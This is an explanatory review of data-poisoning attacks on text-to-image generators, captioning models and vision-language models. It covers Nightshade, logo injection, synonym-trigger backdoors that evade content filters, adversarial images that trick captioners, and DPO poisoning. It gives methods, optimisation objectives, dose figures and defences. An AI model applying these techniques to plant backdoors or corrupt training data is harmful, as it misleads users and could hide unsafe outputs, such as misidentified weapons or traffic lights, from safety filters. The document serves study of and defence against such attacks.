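The first sum measures how badly each caption y_i fits its own image x_i. The second compares the distance between the images with the distance between the captions for every combination of two pairs. Suppose an attacker gives one cat picture the caption "dog", while a clean pair shows a puppy with the caption "puppy". The captions are close but the images are not, so this combination adds to the difficulty. The weight λ, which was 0.8 in the main experiments, sets how much the fit within each pair counts relative to the structure between pairs.

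A single poisoned concept hardly changes the total, because the poison is a small part of the data. The researchers infer that a model can learn the false association about as easily as a true one, and that other concepts should be unaffected. In one experiment, they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to connect "bird" with chandeliers, and the attention map for "bird" showed a clear chandelier. When they poisoned "fish" instead, the map for "bird" still showed a bird. But poisoning "dog" does spoil "puppy", which the analysis doesn't predict because it treats concepts as fully separate.

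Ding and colleagues prove that, if the clean concepts are well separated, some arrangement of the poison makes the training data harder to learn as the number of poisoned concepts grows. They conjecture that, beyond some level of difficulty, the data contains more conflicting associations than the model can learn, so the model produces a weighted average of the images that compete for each word, which shows no recognizable object. The attention maps of the ruined models fit this idea, because they showed scattered noise where a clean model's maps showed an object. The theory can't predict how many poisoned concepts a given generator can withstand.

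To test it, the researchers updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50,000 pairs, including 40 poison pairs for each attacked concept. They counted a generated picture as usable if it matched its prompt and passed an automatic test of visual quality.

| Poisoned concepts | Poison share | Difficulty (visible poison) | Usable pictures (visible poison) | Difficulty (hidden poison) | Usable pictures (hidden poison) |
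|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

Within each kind of poison, pictures were worse when difficulty was greater, as the theory predicts. Pictures of unattacked concepts degraded about as much as pictures of attacked ones. The results were also nearly the same whether the attacked nouns were among the 500 most common or ranked between 1,500 and 2,000 in frequency.

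The numbers support the theory less well in other respects. Almost all of the increase comes from the first sum, which for visible poison rises by about 0.047 for every 10 percentage points of poison. The second sum, which covers graph structure, falls slightly. So the measured difficulty mostly reflects how much of the data is mismatched, and the experiment can't separate that from the number of different concepts attacked. Comparing these models with ones trained on the same number of randomly swapped captions would help.

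The measure also fails to explain the difference between visible and hidden poison. Ding and colleagues attribute the slower collapse under hidden poison to its lower difficulty, but hidden poison at a difficulty of 0.465 left 47 percent of pictures usable, while visible poison at 0.470 left 58 percent. This is probably because the researchers compute difficulty from CLIP embeddings, while Nightshade's changes target a different encoder, so the measure misses much of what the generator learns from.

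The same data damages some models more than others. With 100 poisoned concepts, the share of usable pictures fell from 89 to 18 percent in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where many pictures were blocks of a single colour, and from 88 to 50 percent in SDXL. The researchers suspect that these models' image encoders and decoders, which were refined on high-quality pictures, handle unusual embeddings badly. In a small test with ten classes of images, the unattacked classes did slightly better when six others were poisoned than when two were, the opposite of what one would expect from the theory.

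The collapse is well established, since it occurred in several generators, with both kinds of poison, and in both new and updated models. The graph account helps to picture why conflicting training data might produce noise, but so far it is more a description than an explanation. Ding and colleagues' practical advice doesn't depend on it. They found that standard defences could not repair a collapsed model efficiently, and they recommend restoring a copy saved before the attack.

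### Logos that the captions leave out

Later attacks have used matching pairs for other purposes. Jang, Choi and colleagues presented *Silent Branding Attack* at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. The attack makes generators add a company's logo to pictures even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Each poisoned image visibly contains the logo, perhaps on a backpack or a mug, and the caption describes everything else. The captions are not false, and the images have no hidden features.

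The researchers first noticed the effect when they fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that showed the same toy in many places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. The model then put the toy in every picture they sampled for plain prompts such as "a cozy campfire scene". When an object appears repeatedly with many different captions, no particular word predicts it, so the model learns to include it in pictures generally. The birthday cake in Conceptual Captions was also repeated, but with a fixed caption.

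To hide the logos, the researchers used an image generator trained on the logo to find a place where it would look natural, then painted it in to match the picture's style. Human reviewers and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rarely picked out these pictures, though they easily spotted logos pasted at random. Adding the logos hardly changed the score for how well the images matched their captions.

The attack needs a great deal of poison. The researchers fine-tuned SDXL on one set of high-quality generated pictures and on another of tarot cards, and counted how often the logo appeared for new prompts:

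| Share of training pictures with the logo | General pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

An outsider could never poison such a large share of a dataset with billions of images. A more realistic victim is someone who downloads a fine-tuning set that the attacker has published with the logo in every picture. Tying the logo to a common word made the attack much more efficient. When Jang and colleagues added the logo only to pictures of backpacks, poisoning 5 percent of the data made it appear in 48.5 percent of the pictures generated for backpack prompts.

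The logo can also spread to other models. In four trials, the researchers fine-tuned a fresh model on pictures from a poisoned one. When the first model drew the logo in 51 percent of its pictures, the second drew it in 43 percent. In the weakest trial, the rate fell from 18 to 7 percent, so the effect would probably fade over several generations unless someone kept adding logos.

Because Silent Branding doesn't target a particular encoder, an attacker needs no copy of the victim's model, and the attack also worked on FLUX. However, it has a weakness that Nightshade lacks, which is that anyone who compares many of the pictures can see the logo, even though each picture looks fine alone. GPT-4o could find the repeated logo when the researchers gave it several pictures at once and asked about the set. They left doing this efficiently for a large dataset to future work.

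### A trigger made of ordinary words

A company would soon notice if its generator drew cats for "dog", but a backdoor can stay unnoticed for much longer. Most earlier backdoors for image generators relied on visibly mismatched image-caption pairs, which a filter might catch. *Towards Human-Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (CVPR 2026) presents a backdoor whose poisoned images appear to match their captions.

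The attack changes both the image and its caption. The attacker adds nearly invisible noise to the image, which serves a similar purpose to Nightshade's alterations. In the caption, the attacker replaces a word with a synonym and rearranges the sentence without changing its meaning. The synonym and sentence structure together form the trigger. After training, a prompt containing both can make the model produce harmful or inappropriate pictures, while its other output remains largely normal. The researchers report a high success rate and say that the attack evaded mainstream defences, including commercial content filters.

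The paper describes this as the first clean-label backdoor for text-to-image models. Duan and colleagues had already hidden a false association in matching pictures, but they did it in preference data, while the new attack puts the backdoor in the captioned images. The trigger is also much harder to search for. A defender can look for strange symbols or a made-up word in captions, but a slightly unusual way of describing a woman on the telephone looks like ordinary variation among writers.

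### Poison as protest

Shan and colleagues intended Nightshade mainly as a tool for artists and other image owners. Glaze has the narrower aim of stopping someone from fine-tuning a model on 10 or 20 works by one artist, and it assumes that most of those works have been altered. Nightshade targets the base model, so the damage affects everyone who uses that model.

Shan and colleagues argue that poisoning is the only way owners can enforce a refusal to have their images used for training. A website can ask crawlers to stay away, and an artist can join an opt-out list, but a developer can ignore both, and the owner has no reliable way to find out. If a few altered pictures might damage a model's ability to depict a concept, taking pictures without permission becomes risky and paying for a licence becomes more attractive. Owners don't need to know which sites a crawler will visit, because they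 can post altered pictures widely and hope that a small fraction ends up in the training data. The researchers also note that making a trained model unlearn the poisoned images is impractical at this scale, so a developer who discovers the damage may have to return to an older version.

Nightshade's developers released it as a free app for Windows and Mac, and people downloaded it 250,000 times in the first five days. The developers informed Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it.

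Deterrence requires only a credible chance of harm, but ordinary use differs from the experiments in ways that lower this chance. In each experiment, one attacker chose the captions and pushed a concept toward a single other concept. If one artist's dogs resemble cats to the encoder and another's resemble cars, each artist's poison may weaken the other's, just as clean images do. Shan and colleagues suggest that owners coordinate. Disney, for example, could agree with other companies on how to poison "mermaid". That is plausible for a few large studios, but much harder for thousands of independent artists. Developers may also replace an artist's captions, though doing so did little to stop the attack in the researchers' own test.

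Another objection is ethical, because poisoning also harms people other than the developer who used the pictures without permission. Someone who pays for a generator and asks for a dog gets a worse picture, and a developer who collected an altered picture with permission might be harmed too. Supporters can reply that no one has to train on these pictures, and that a developer can get clean copies by asking the owner first.

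### Removing the alterations

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer might be able to clean the pictures instead. The method exploits the fact that artists' tools have to be public to be useful. Anyone can run Nightshade on ordinary pictures and get as many before-and-after examples as they want, and a neural network can learn from these what the alterations have in common.

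*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) outlines how LightShed works. A network learns to ignore what a picture shows and reproduce only the alteration. If the network finds enough alteration, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the reconstructed alteration to get something close to the original. This works because the alterations are much more regular than they look. Changes that push many different photographs in a similar direction for the same encoder tend to share a structure that the network can learn.

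In the team's tests, LightShed detected 99.98 percent of the Nightshade pictures and wrongly flagged none of the clean ones. It did far better than the filters Shan and colleagues had tried, which didn't learn from examples of the poison. But its test was also easier, because LightShed had been trained to detect Nightshade. A redesigned Nightshade might evade detection until someone trained a new version of LightShed, though the team found that one model could recognise pictures from several protection tools.

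Shan and colleagues had answered part of this challenge in advance. They argued that if a developer detects altered pictures and throws them out, Nightshade has worked as a "do-not-train" label that a crawler cannot ignore. This is a good reply to detection, because the artist wanted to keep the picture out of the training data. It doesn't address methods that remove the alteration, which let the developer keep the picture and train on it safely. Shan and colleagues also argued that any filter would have to process millions or billions of pictures. But large developers already run several models over every picture they collect, so the extra computation for one more network is unlikely to deter them.

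The LightShed team concluded in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) that such tools "offer only a false sense of protection". The team doesn't side with the developers, however. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know they are still at risk and that she hopes for better tools. The project page offers the code only on request and for research.

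*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that LightShed failed to effectively remove the alterations made by Mist, another protection tool, but that an ordinary image model could remove them better. In 87 to 100 percent of comparisons, people thought pictures cleaned with GPT-4o suited the intended concept better than those cleaned with LightShed or another existing method. A developer with a general image editor may not need a special remover for each tool.

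Artists are also at a disadvantage over time. Once a crawler has copied an altered picture, the artist can't strengthen the alteration in that copy, while the developer can wait for a better way to remove it. Nightshade may still deter careless developers, or those without the staff to clean their data. It is much weaker protection against a large company determined to use the pictures.

Whether Nightshade has harmed any generator in public use is unknown. Shan and colleagues' results all come from models they trained themselves, and the number of downloads doesn't measure how many altered pictures people posted or how many reached a training set. Outsiders would struggle to find out. A company that caught the damage during testing could discard the model without telling anyone, and a user who gets a six-legged dog can't tell whether poison or an ordinary error caused it.

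## When the captioning model is tricked into writing the false caption

Most developers of image generators now use a vision-language model (VLM) to write a new caption for each picture instead of relying on captions from the web. This practice, called recaptioning, removes false text that an attacker has put on a web page. It also creates a new weakness, because an attacker who can mislead the VLM into writing false captions doesn't have to write any.

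### Why developers rewrite captions

OpenAI made recaptioning popular in 2023 with its generator DALL-E 3. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, Betker, Goh and colleagues argued that generators often ignored parts of a prompt because their training captions were poor. In one of their examples, the alt text for a photograph of an iron on a quilt was "is he finished...just about!"

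Their captioner was a language model that received a picture's CLIP embedding and predicted a caption word by word. It had first learned from ordinary web pairs, so it left out as much detail as web captions do. The team then trained it on a small set of long descriptions that covered the background, the colours and any visible text. They trained DALL-E 3 on 95 percent new captions and 5 percent originals. The originals were meant to stop the generator from picking up the captioner's habits, such as starting every caption with "a".

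At about the same time, Google researchers measured the benefit in *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (Segalis, Valevski and colleagues, 2023). They asked people to rate the accuracy and completeness of captions for 100 pictures on a five-point scale. Alt text averaged 2.9, and long model-written captions averaged 4.3. The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 further on about ten million pictures with new captions, and the share of its pictures that followed an everyday prompt rose from 29 to 48 percent. The same training with the original alt text reached only 33 percent, so most of the gain came from the captions.

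In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) looked up how the makers of 13 generators from 2022 to 2024 had captioned their training images. They found no information for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Lumina-T2X or FLUX. Of the other ten, all eight from DALL-E 3 onward used captions written by a VLM. OpenAI and Google used their own captioners, and the rest used models that anyone, including an attacker, could download.

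### Generators released in 2026

Developers still recaption in 2026, often with much stronger models. Microsoft's *Lens* (2026) describes a generator trained on 800 million pictures, all captioned by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in an average of 109 words. The team chose long, detailed captions partly because they are closer to the prompts people write. *Pristine Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and *i1* used the open model Qwen3-VL to write several captions for each picture. Recaptioning can also take little computing time. *GPIC* (2026), an open collection of 100 million pictures, used a small version of Qwen3-VL to caption all of them in about 1,500 hours of GPU time.

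Some developers still use web text. *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a generator that learns from alt text, tags and page titles alongside model-written captions. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists four kinds of purpose-made captions, including one that adds background knowledge about the picture. It also describes removing pairs that CLIP scores as a poor match.

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that almost nothing is public about how Google built Nano Banana or OpenAI built GPT-Image-2, two of the leading commercial generators. Both companies recaptioned training images for their earlier generators, so they probably still do.

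### What new captions fix and what they miss

Recaptioning is a very good defence against crude poison. The captioner never reads the false caption, so it simply describes the picture.

The protection is only partial if the developer keeps some of the original text. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) explains that the makers of Stable Diffusion 3 kept half because they worried that the generator would forget things the captioner didn't know about. With that mixture, the generator still sees each false caption about half the time, so 1,000 crude poison pairs might have the effect of 500. In the small new model that Shan and colleagues trained, 500 pairs were enough to corrupt a word 77 percent of the time. With DALL-E 3's mixture, 1,000 pairs would have the effect of only about 50.

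Recaptioning hardly affects Nightshade, whose altered dog pictures still look like dogs. Shan and colleagues replaced every caption in their training data with one from BLIP, an earlier captioning model, and the attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points. BLIP's captions usually still mentioned the dog or something related, which is what Nightshade needs. The researchers suggest that a more robust captioner might help, but this seems doubtful, because a captioner that matches human perception more closely will write "dog" more reliably.

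Captioners also make mistakes without an attacker. In *VIVECaption*, Ananth, Liu and Cai (2026) warn that VLMs invent details and misjudge how objects relate, which creates mismatched pairs and makes generators worse. These errors could be more harmful than the scattered errors in alt text, because a single captioner may make the same mistake about every similar picture. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* reports that recaptioned datasets rarely come with checks of how well the captions fit the pictures. Developers who reuse these datasets may therefore not notice the errors.

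### A statue that the captioner takes for a cat

Wu and colleagues tried to cause such mistakes deliberately. In their main example, the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when people ask for a cat, so "cat" is the target concept and "statue" is the destination concept. The attacker starts with one photograph of a statue and one of a cat. An optimisation program then looks for a small change to the statue photograph that makes the captioner's image encoder represent it like the cat:

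$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\phi(x_s+\delta),\ \phi(x_c)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\epsilon$$

Here x_s is the statue photograph, x_c is the cat photograph, δ is the change to the statue's pixels and φ is the image encoder. The limit ε keeps the change hard to see. In the main experiments, no pixel could change by more than 16 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale.

The attacker posts the altered image of a statue and waits for a developer to collect it. The encoder passes cat-like features to the captioner's language model, which writes a fluent caption about a cat. The developer's own software then pairs that caption with the statue image, and the generator trains on the pair.

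The result is an ordinary dirty-label poison pair, but the attacker supplied only the picture. This makes some routes into a training set more useful to an attacker. For example, someone who buys an expired domain controls only the pictures, which is enough if the developer recaptions them.

Nightshade works best when the attacker has a copy of the generator's image encoder, while Wu and colleagues' attack requires a copy of the captioner. The generator's design matters much less in their attack because the generator learns from a picture that actually shows a statue. One set of altered pictures could affect every generator whose developer used the same captioner.

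### Fooling open captioners

Wu and colleagues tested the attack on three open captioners: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. They took pictures from LAION-Aesthetic and from Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection that consists largely of high-resolution photographs. For each collection, they chose 25 combinations of target and destination from the 100 most common concepts. They measured the captions in three ways:

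- The mislabelling success rate is the share of altered pictures that get the false caption. The caption has to mention the cat and not the statue, and CLIP has to score it as a better match for the cat photograph than for the statue photograph.
- The adversarial alignment rate compares how well the false caption fits the cat photograph with how well the captioner's normal caption for that photograph fits it. A score of 1 means that the two fit equally well.
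- The benign alignment rate makes the same comparison for the original statue photograph. A score near 0 means that the caption gives away almost nothing about the statue.

The attack succeeded for 71 to 73 percent of the LAION pictures and 89 to 93 percent of the Photo-Concept-Bucket pictures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the LAION pictures were harder because many show one object on a plain background, which leaves less detail to hide the changes in. Successful attacks were very precise, with adversarial alignment between 0.90 and 0.97 and benign alignment never above 0.06.

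The developer's instructions to the captioner had little effect on the attack. The researchers tried five prompts, including requests for the shortest possible caption and for the most detailed one, and adversarial alignment with CogVLM stayed between 0.94 and 0.98. This matters because generators now usually learn from long captions, while most of the experiments used captions of at most twenty words.

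### Training generators on the false captions

The team then fine-tuned three finished generators on 12,500 pairs each, including 125 poison pairs for each of 25 target concepts. For comparison, they did the same with crude poison, made of unaltered pictures with false captions. These are the results for Photo-Concept-Bucket pictures, with CogVLM as the captioner:

| Generator | Success with altered pictures | Success with crude poison |
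|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 95% | 85% |
| SDXL | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | 99% | 100% |

As in Shan and colleagues' experiments, a picture counted as a success if a CLIP classifier did not assign it to the target concept, though many of the successes showed the destination concept. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored 9 percent on this measure.

Wu and colleagues conclude that their altered pictures poison a generator more effectively than crude mismatches. They suggest that the hidden changes increase the training error, which makes the generator change more at each step. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the altered pictures did better by 1 to 10 percentage points in all six combinations of collection and captioner. But the advantage almost disappeared on SDXL and reversed slightly on FLUX, so it may not hold for larger generators.

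The success rates are weaker evidence about real generators than they seem. The researchers used only pictures that the captioner had already mislabelled. At the rates they measured, an attacker would have to add between 134 and 176 altered pictures to the data to get 125 false captions. This is a small correction, since the failed pictures would just get correct captions about statues.

The amount of poison matters much more. The 3,125 poison pairs made up a quarter of the training data, and the 125 pairs for each target concept made up 1 percent. Shan and colleagues used the same share when they corrupted a finished generator with 1,000 crude mismatches. So 125 pictures per concept were probably enough here because the training set was small, not because the attack was eight times as strong.

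Judging by the published training settings, Stable Diffusion 2.1 also went through its 12,500 pairs about 100 times, and FLUX about 26 times. A developer who trains on hundreds of millions of pictures would repeat each one far less often. With a quarter of the data poisoned, some of the failures may reflect the general damage that Ding and colleagues saw when they poisoned many concepts at once.

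Smaller doses also had a clear effect. Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed to draw the target 58 percent of the time with 25 poison pairs per concept, and 82 percent with 50. Twenty-five pairs are 0.2 percent of the training data, but if the attack still covered all 25 concepts, the total was 5 percent.

In the experiment closest to building a new generator, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 LAION pictures with captions from LLaVA. They included 500 poison pairs for each of 25 concepts, or 2.5 percent of the data in total, and the success rate was 97 percent. They trained only one model because the training took ten days on one GPU. Even so, the training was very short by the standards of a real generator. The model was trained on about 2.6 million pictures, counting repeats, compared with about a billion for each of the test models in Betker and colleagues'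 caption experiments. A model with so little training would probably often fail to draw a cat even without poison, so the 9 percent failure rate of the finished Stable Diffusion 2.1 is too low a baseline for this result.

These experiments show convincingly that a generator learns from a captioner's false captions much as it learns from an attacker's. They don't show that a few hundred altered pictures could corrupt a common word in a generator like *Lens*, which learned from 800 million.

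### Captioners that the attacker cannot copy

Fewer than 1 percent of the pictures made to fool one captioner also fooled a captioner that the attacker had no copy of. To make pictures that would fool more captioners, Wu and colleagues optimised each one against eight public CLIP encoders at once. The new pictures fooled LLaVA 73 percent of the time and BLIP-3 81 percent, but CogVLM only 19 percent. The researchers suggest this is because CogVLM's image encoder differs more from the eight they used.

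The researchers also tried two commercial captioning services. Microsoft's mislabelled 42 percent of the altered pictures and Google's mislabelled 45 percent. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on only the pictures that had fooled a service, paired with that service's captions. The generator failed to draw the target 82 percent of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73 percent of the time with Google's. The "over 73%" success rate in the paper's summary refers to this second stage, not to the captioning errors.

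An attacker could make the same selection, since anyone can have a picture captioned for a fraction of a cent. But the test used only the four combinations of concepts that had been easiest to mislabel earlier, so other combinations would probably do worse.

It is also unclear how well these pictures would work on the captioners of 2026. Nobody seems to have tried the full attack on GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Qwen3-VL, and CogVLM's result shows that a different encoder can stop most of it. But captioning models in general are still easy to mislead. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports that changing about 1 percent of a picture's patches, the small squares the encoder divides it into, fooled the captioners it tested 94 to 96 percent of the time. Open captioners such as Qwen3-VL are more exposed because an attacker can download a copy and optimise against it directly.

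The developer can also tell the captioner what a picture shows. *Pristine Models* gave Gemini each picture with its ImageNet category, which Gemini used to name the main subject. If the captioner is given the label "statue", it should be harder to trick into captioning the picture as a cat. This works for ImageNet because the dataset is curated. For a picture from the open web, the only available label is often the alt text, which the attacker may have written.

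Wu and colleagues reported the weakness to both companies. Microsoft replied that the weakness had no security impact. The researchers, several of whom also worked on Nightshade, see the attack as another way for artists to discourage unauthorised training. They plan to release a tool called Hemlock for this purpose.

### Cleaning pictures before captioning them

The hidden changes are delicate, so a developer can try to destroy them by degrading a copy of each picture before the captioner sees it. The generator still trains on the original picture, so the developer loses little. Wu and colleagues tested three such treatments, first against the basic attack and then against an attacker who knew which defences the developer used and had designed the pictures to survive them:

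| Treatment | Mislabelled, basic attack | Poisoning success, basic attack | Mislabelled, prepared attacker | Poisoning success, prepared attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 4% | 89% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 9% | 42% | 76% |
| Added noise | 26% | 58% | 63% | 86% |

JPEG compression, which almost every image program can do, stopped the basic attack completely. Added noise was a much weaker defence than its 26 percent mislabelling rate suggests. At that rate, 125 pictures per concept would still leave about 33 poison pairs, and the low-dose experiment showed that 25 could do serious damage.

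The prepared attacker recovered most of the lost success, but it knew the defences in full, which is unrealistic. A developer could keep the treatment secret or vary it from picture to picture. Secrecy might not help much, though, because the pictures optimised against eight encoders survived all three treatments at least 70 percent of the time, even though the researchers had not designed them to.

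Checking the finished pairs gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues tested four filters, each set to discard 5 percent of the clean pairs. Filters for picture quality and caption quality caught almost none of the poison, since the pictures look good and the captions read well. A filter for unusually high training error caught 45 percent. A filter that used CLIP to compare each picture with its new caption caught all of the basic poison, but only 6 percent of the prepared attacker's poison. It caught only 13 percent of the pictures optimised against eight encoders, perhaps because those encoders were versions of CLIP.

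Diffusion purification worked much better. It adds noise to a picture and then removes it with an image generator, which tends to erase small hidden changes. This reduced mislabelling to 1.7 percent, even for the prepared attacker's pictures.

Purification made the captions worse for every picture because it blurred or altered real details too. The average match between clean pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24 on CLIP's similarity scale. Developers commonly discard pairs that score below 0.2, which would have removed more than a quarter of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned a generator on purified data, its picture for a prompt about two small birds on rocks contained no birds.

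Purification was also slow. Cleaning 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one older GPU, or about 45 seconds per picture. At that speed, cleaning the 800 million pictures behind *Lens* would take more than a thousand years of GPU time. By comparison, *GPIC*'s captioner took about a twentieth of a second per picture, on a much faster GPU. Both problems may ease, since the researchers used a 2022 purifier with its default settings. The ordinary image-editing models that can clean artists' protected pictures might also do this job with less damage.

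### Using several captioners

A developer can also use more than one model to caption each picture. Nvidia did this for its generator SANA, mainly to get better captions. Each model wrote a caption, and the software chose one at random, with better odds for captions that CLIP scored as a closer match.

Wu and colleagues copied this system with their three captioners and tested it against the prepared attacker. When the software chose among the captions almost at random, only 38 percent of the altered pictures got a false caption, roughly what one would expect if the attack fooled one of the three captioners. The generator still failed to draw the target 60 percent of the time. When the software always chose the caption with the highest CLIP score, 99 percent of the pictures got a false caption, more than with a single captioner. The attacker had altered the pictures to mislead CLIP as well,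 so the false caption nearly always scored highest.

A more cautious developer could use the extra captions as a check and set aside any picture when the captioners disagree about its main subject. Open datasets already contain the captions needed for this. Aubin and colleagues, for example, captioned their pictures with four different models. The check would work best if the captioners had very different image encoders, because pictures optimised against many encoders at once fooled both LLaVA and BLIP-3 most of the time. Several captions from the same model, as in *i1*, would add little protection, since they all depend on the same encoder.

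## What can go wrong when unsafe objects are learned under the wrong name

A model that learns the wrong name for a dangerous object can do more harm than one that draws cats for "dog". In a hypothetical attack, someone plants photographs of real pistols with captions about toys in the training data of three kinds of model. A user shows a vision-language model (VLM) a photograph of a pistol, and it answers that the object is a toy. A safety filter built on CLIP lets pictures of pistols through because it now embeds them close to toys. A text-to-image model draws a pistol when someone asks for a toy.

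The same poisoned pairs might corrupt the VLM and the filter but barely affect the generator. The VLM and the filter start from a picture, so the poison competes with correctly captioned pictures of pistols. But the generator starts from the word "toy", so there the poison competes with correctly captioned pictures of dolls, blocks and toy trains, which are probably far more numerous. An attacker would have a better chance of corrupting the generator with "toy gun", which is rarer than "toy" and already appears with pictures that look like pistols.

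Several teams have measured similar errors with other subjects, including warning lights, hateful memes, road scenes and chest X-rays. Applying their results to pistols is an inference.

### A warning light with the wrong meaning

In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a vision-language model mistake a car's check-engine light for its low-fuel light. A driver who believed that answer might fill the tank and keep driving with a faulty engine.

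The poison pairs look correct. The attacker takes a photograph of a low-fuel light, has a VLM describe it, and has a language model rewrite the description so that it clearly mentions low fuel. As in the attack on captioning models, the attacker then makes small pixel changes so that the VLM's image encoder represents the photograph much like one of a check-engine light. The encoder stays fixed during fine-tuning, so the rest of the model learns to write about low fuel when it receives the features of a check-engine light. In the pistol example, the attacker would plant accurately captioned pictures of toys, altered so that the encoder represents them much like pictures of pistols.

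The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 3,500 clean pairs with detailed descriptions, plus a varying number of poison pairs. With 50 poison pairs, the model gave the wrong meaning for more than 80 percent of 200 new photographs of check-engine lights. With the same number, it identified Donald Trump as Joe Biden more than 95 percent of the time. Even with 30 poison pairs, the attack succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The test photographs were unaltered, so anyone who used the model could have received these answers.

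Another attack made the model describe junk food as healthy, and a third made it describe video games as good for children's physical health. The video game result is weaker evidence because the model gave that answer for about half of the pictures even without poison. Human raters found the poisoned answers coherent, so a model that falsely called a dangerous object safe might also give plausible reasons, which could make the answer more convincing.

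Fifty pairs were enough in a very small fine-tuning set. The original LLaVA team used 158,000 examples at this stage, and Xu and colleagues didn't test a set of that size. The number of poisoned pairs needed would probably depend mostly on how many clean examples showed the same object. A general collection might contain thousands of pictures of cars but very few of warning lights.

The attack generally still worked, though less well, when the researchers made the poison with a different VLM. JPEG compression had completely stopped the basic attack on captioning models, but this attack survived it in three of the four tasks, so compression is not a dependable defence against hidden changes in general.

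### A red light called green

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, attacked newer models at a later stage of training. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without first building a separate reward model. Each example has an image x, a question q, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. The loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x,q)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x,q)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x,q)}\right]\right)$$

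Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a scaling factor. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was at the start.

In the traffic-light attack, every poison example shows a green light and prefers "green" to "red". The question, answers and choice are all correct, and only the pixels carry the attack. The attacker works out which change to the model's weights would make it prefer "green" for photographs of *red* lights. The program then alters the green-light picture so that training on it pushes the weights in nearly that direction. It does this by maximising

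$$\Gamma=\frac{\langle g_t,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}$$

where g_t is the gradient of the model's preference for the correct answer on red lights, and g_p is the gradient of the training loss on the poison. Training moves the weights against g_p, so when the two gradients point the same way, it also reduces the preference for the correct answer. The attacker then keeps the examples with the largest predicted effect.

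The clean training set had 12,283 preference examples, so a 2 percent dose was about 250 poison examples. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model. For comparison, the last column shows a crude attack that simply prefers the false answer for unaltered pictures:

| False answer | Poison share | Without an attack | Hidden changes | Visibly false choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump is Biden | 2% | 0% | 79.8% | 83.8% |
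| A red car is blue | 5% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 64.0% |
| A red traffic light is green | 2% | 1.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |

The attacker lost very little by hiding the error. The poisoned model also answered correctly for 97.2 percent of green lights, so it had not simply become worse at recognising traffic lights. Random pixel changes of the same maximum size had almost no effect, which shows that the attack depended on the particular changes made.

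The method used in *Shadowcast*, which matches image features, succeeded here only 12.5 percent of the time for Trump and about 2 percent of the time for the cars and traffic lights. An attack that works on captions therefore does not necessarily work on preference training.

Jian and Yang also repeated the junk-food attack. With 2 percent poison, Qwen3-VL-2B called junk food healthy in 97 percent of test images, compared with 48.5 percent for InternVL3.5-8B, another open model. With 5 percent poison, the rate for InternVL3.5-8B rose to 73.5 percent.

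The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights from before preference training, so open models are more exposed. But keeping the weights secret may not be enough if the model resembles one that an attacker can download. Poison made for Qwen3-VL-2B succeeded between 12.5 and 59 percent of the time on three other models, depending on the model and task. The traffic-light attack transferred best, at 41 to 59 percent.

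This experiment measured answers to "What color is the traffic light?" and did not put the model in control of a car, where calling a red light green would be an obvious hazard.

### Hateful pictures from harmless prompts

For image generators, the closest evidence comes from *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023), by a different team from the one that tricked captioning models. Wu, Yu and colleagues made Stable Diffusion 2 draw hateful memes for the prompt "a photo of a cat". They used a crude poison, variants of a meme that all had that prompt as their caption.

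With 20 pairs, the generated pictures closely resembled the chosen meme for all four memes tested. Five pairs were enough for Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, but not for Pepe the Frog. The researchers scored the pictures by their average similarity to the meme, so a score of 77 percent doesn't mean that 77 percent of the pictures were hateful. Pictures of different things can also have high similarity scores. By a related measure, the clean model's pictures of cats and trucks were 60 percent similar.

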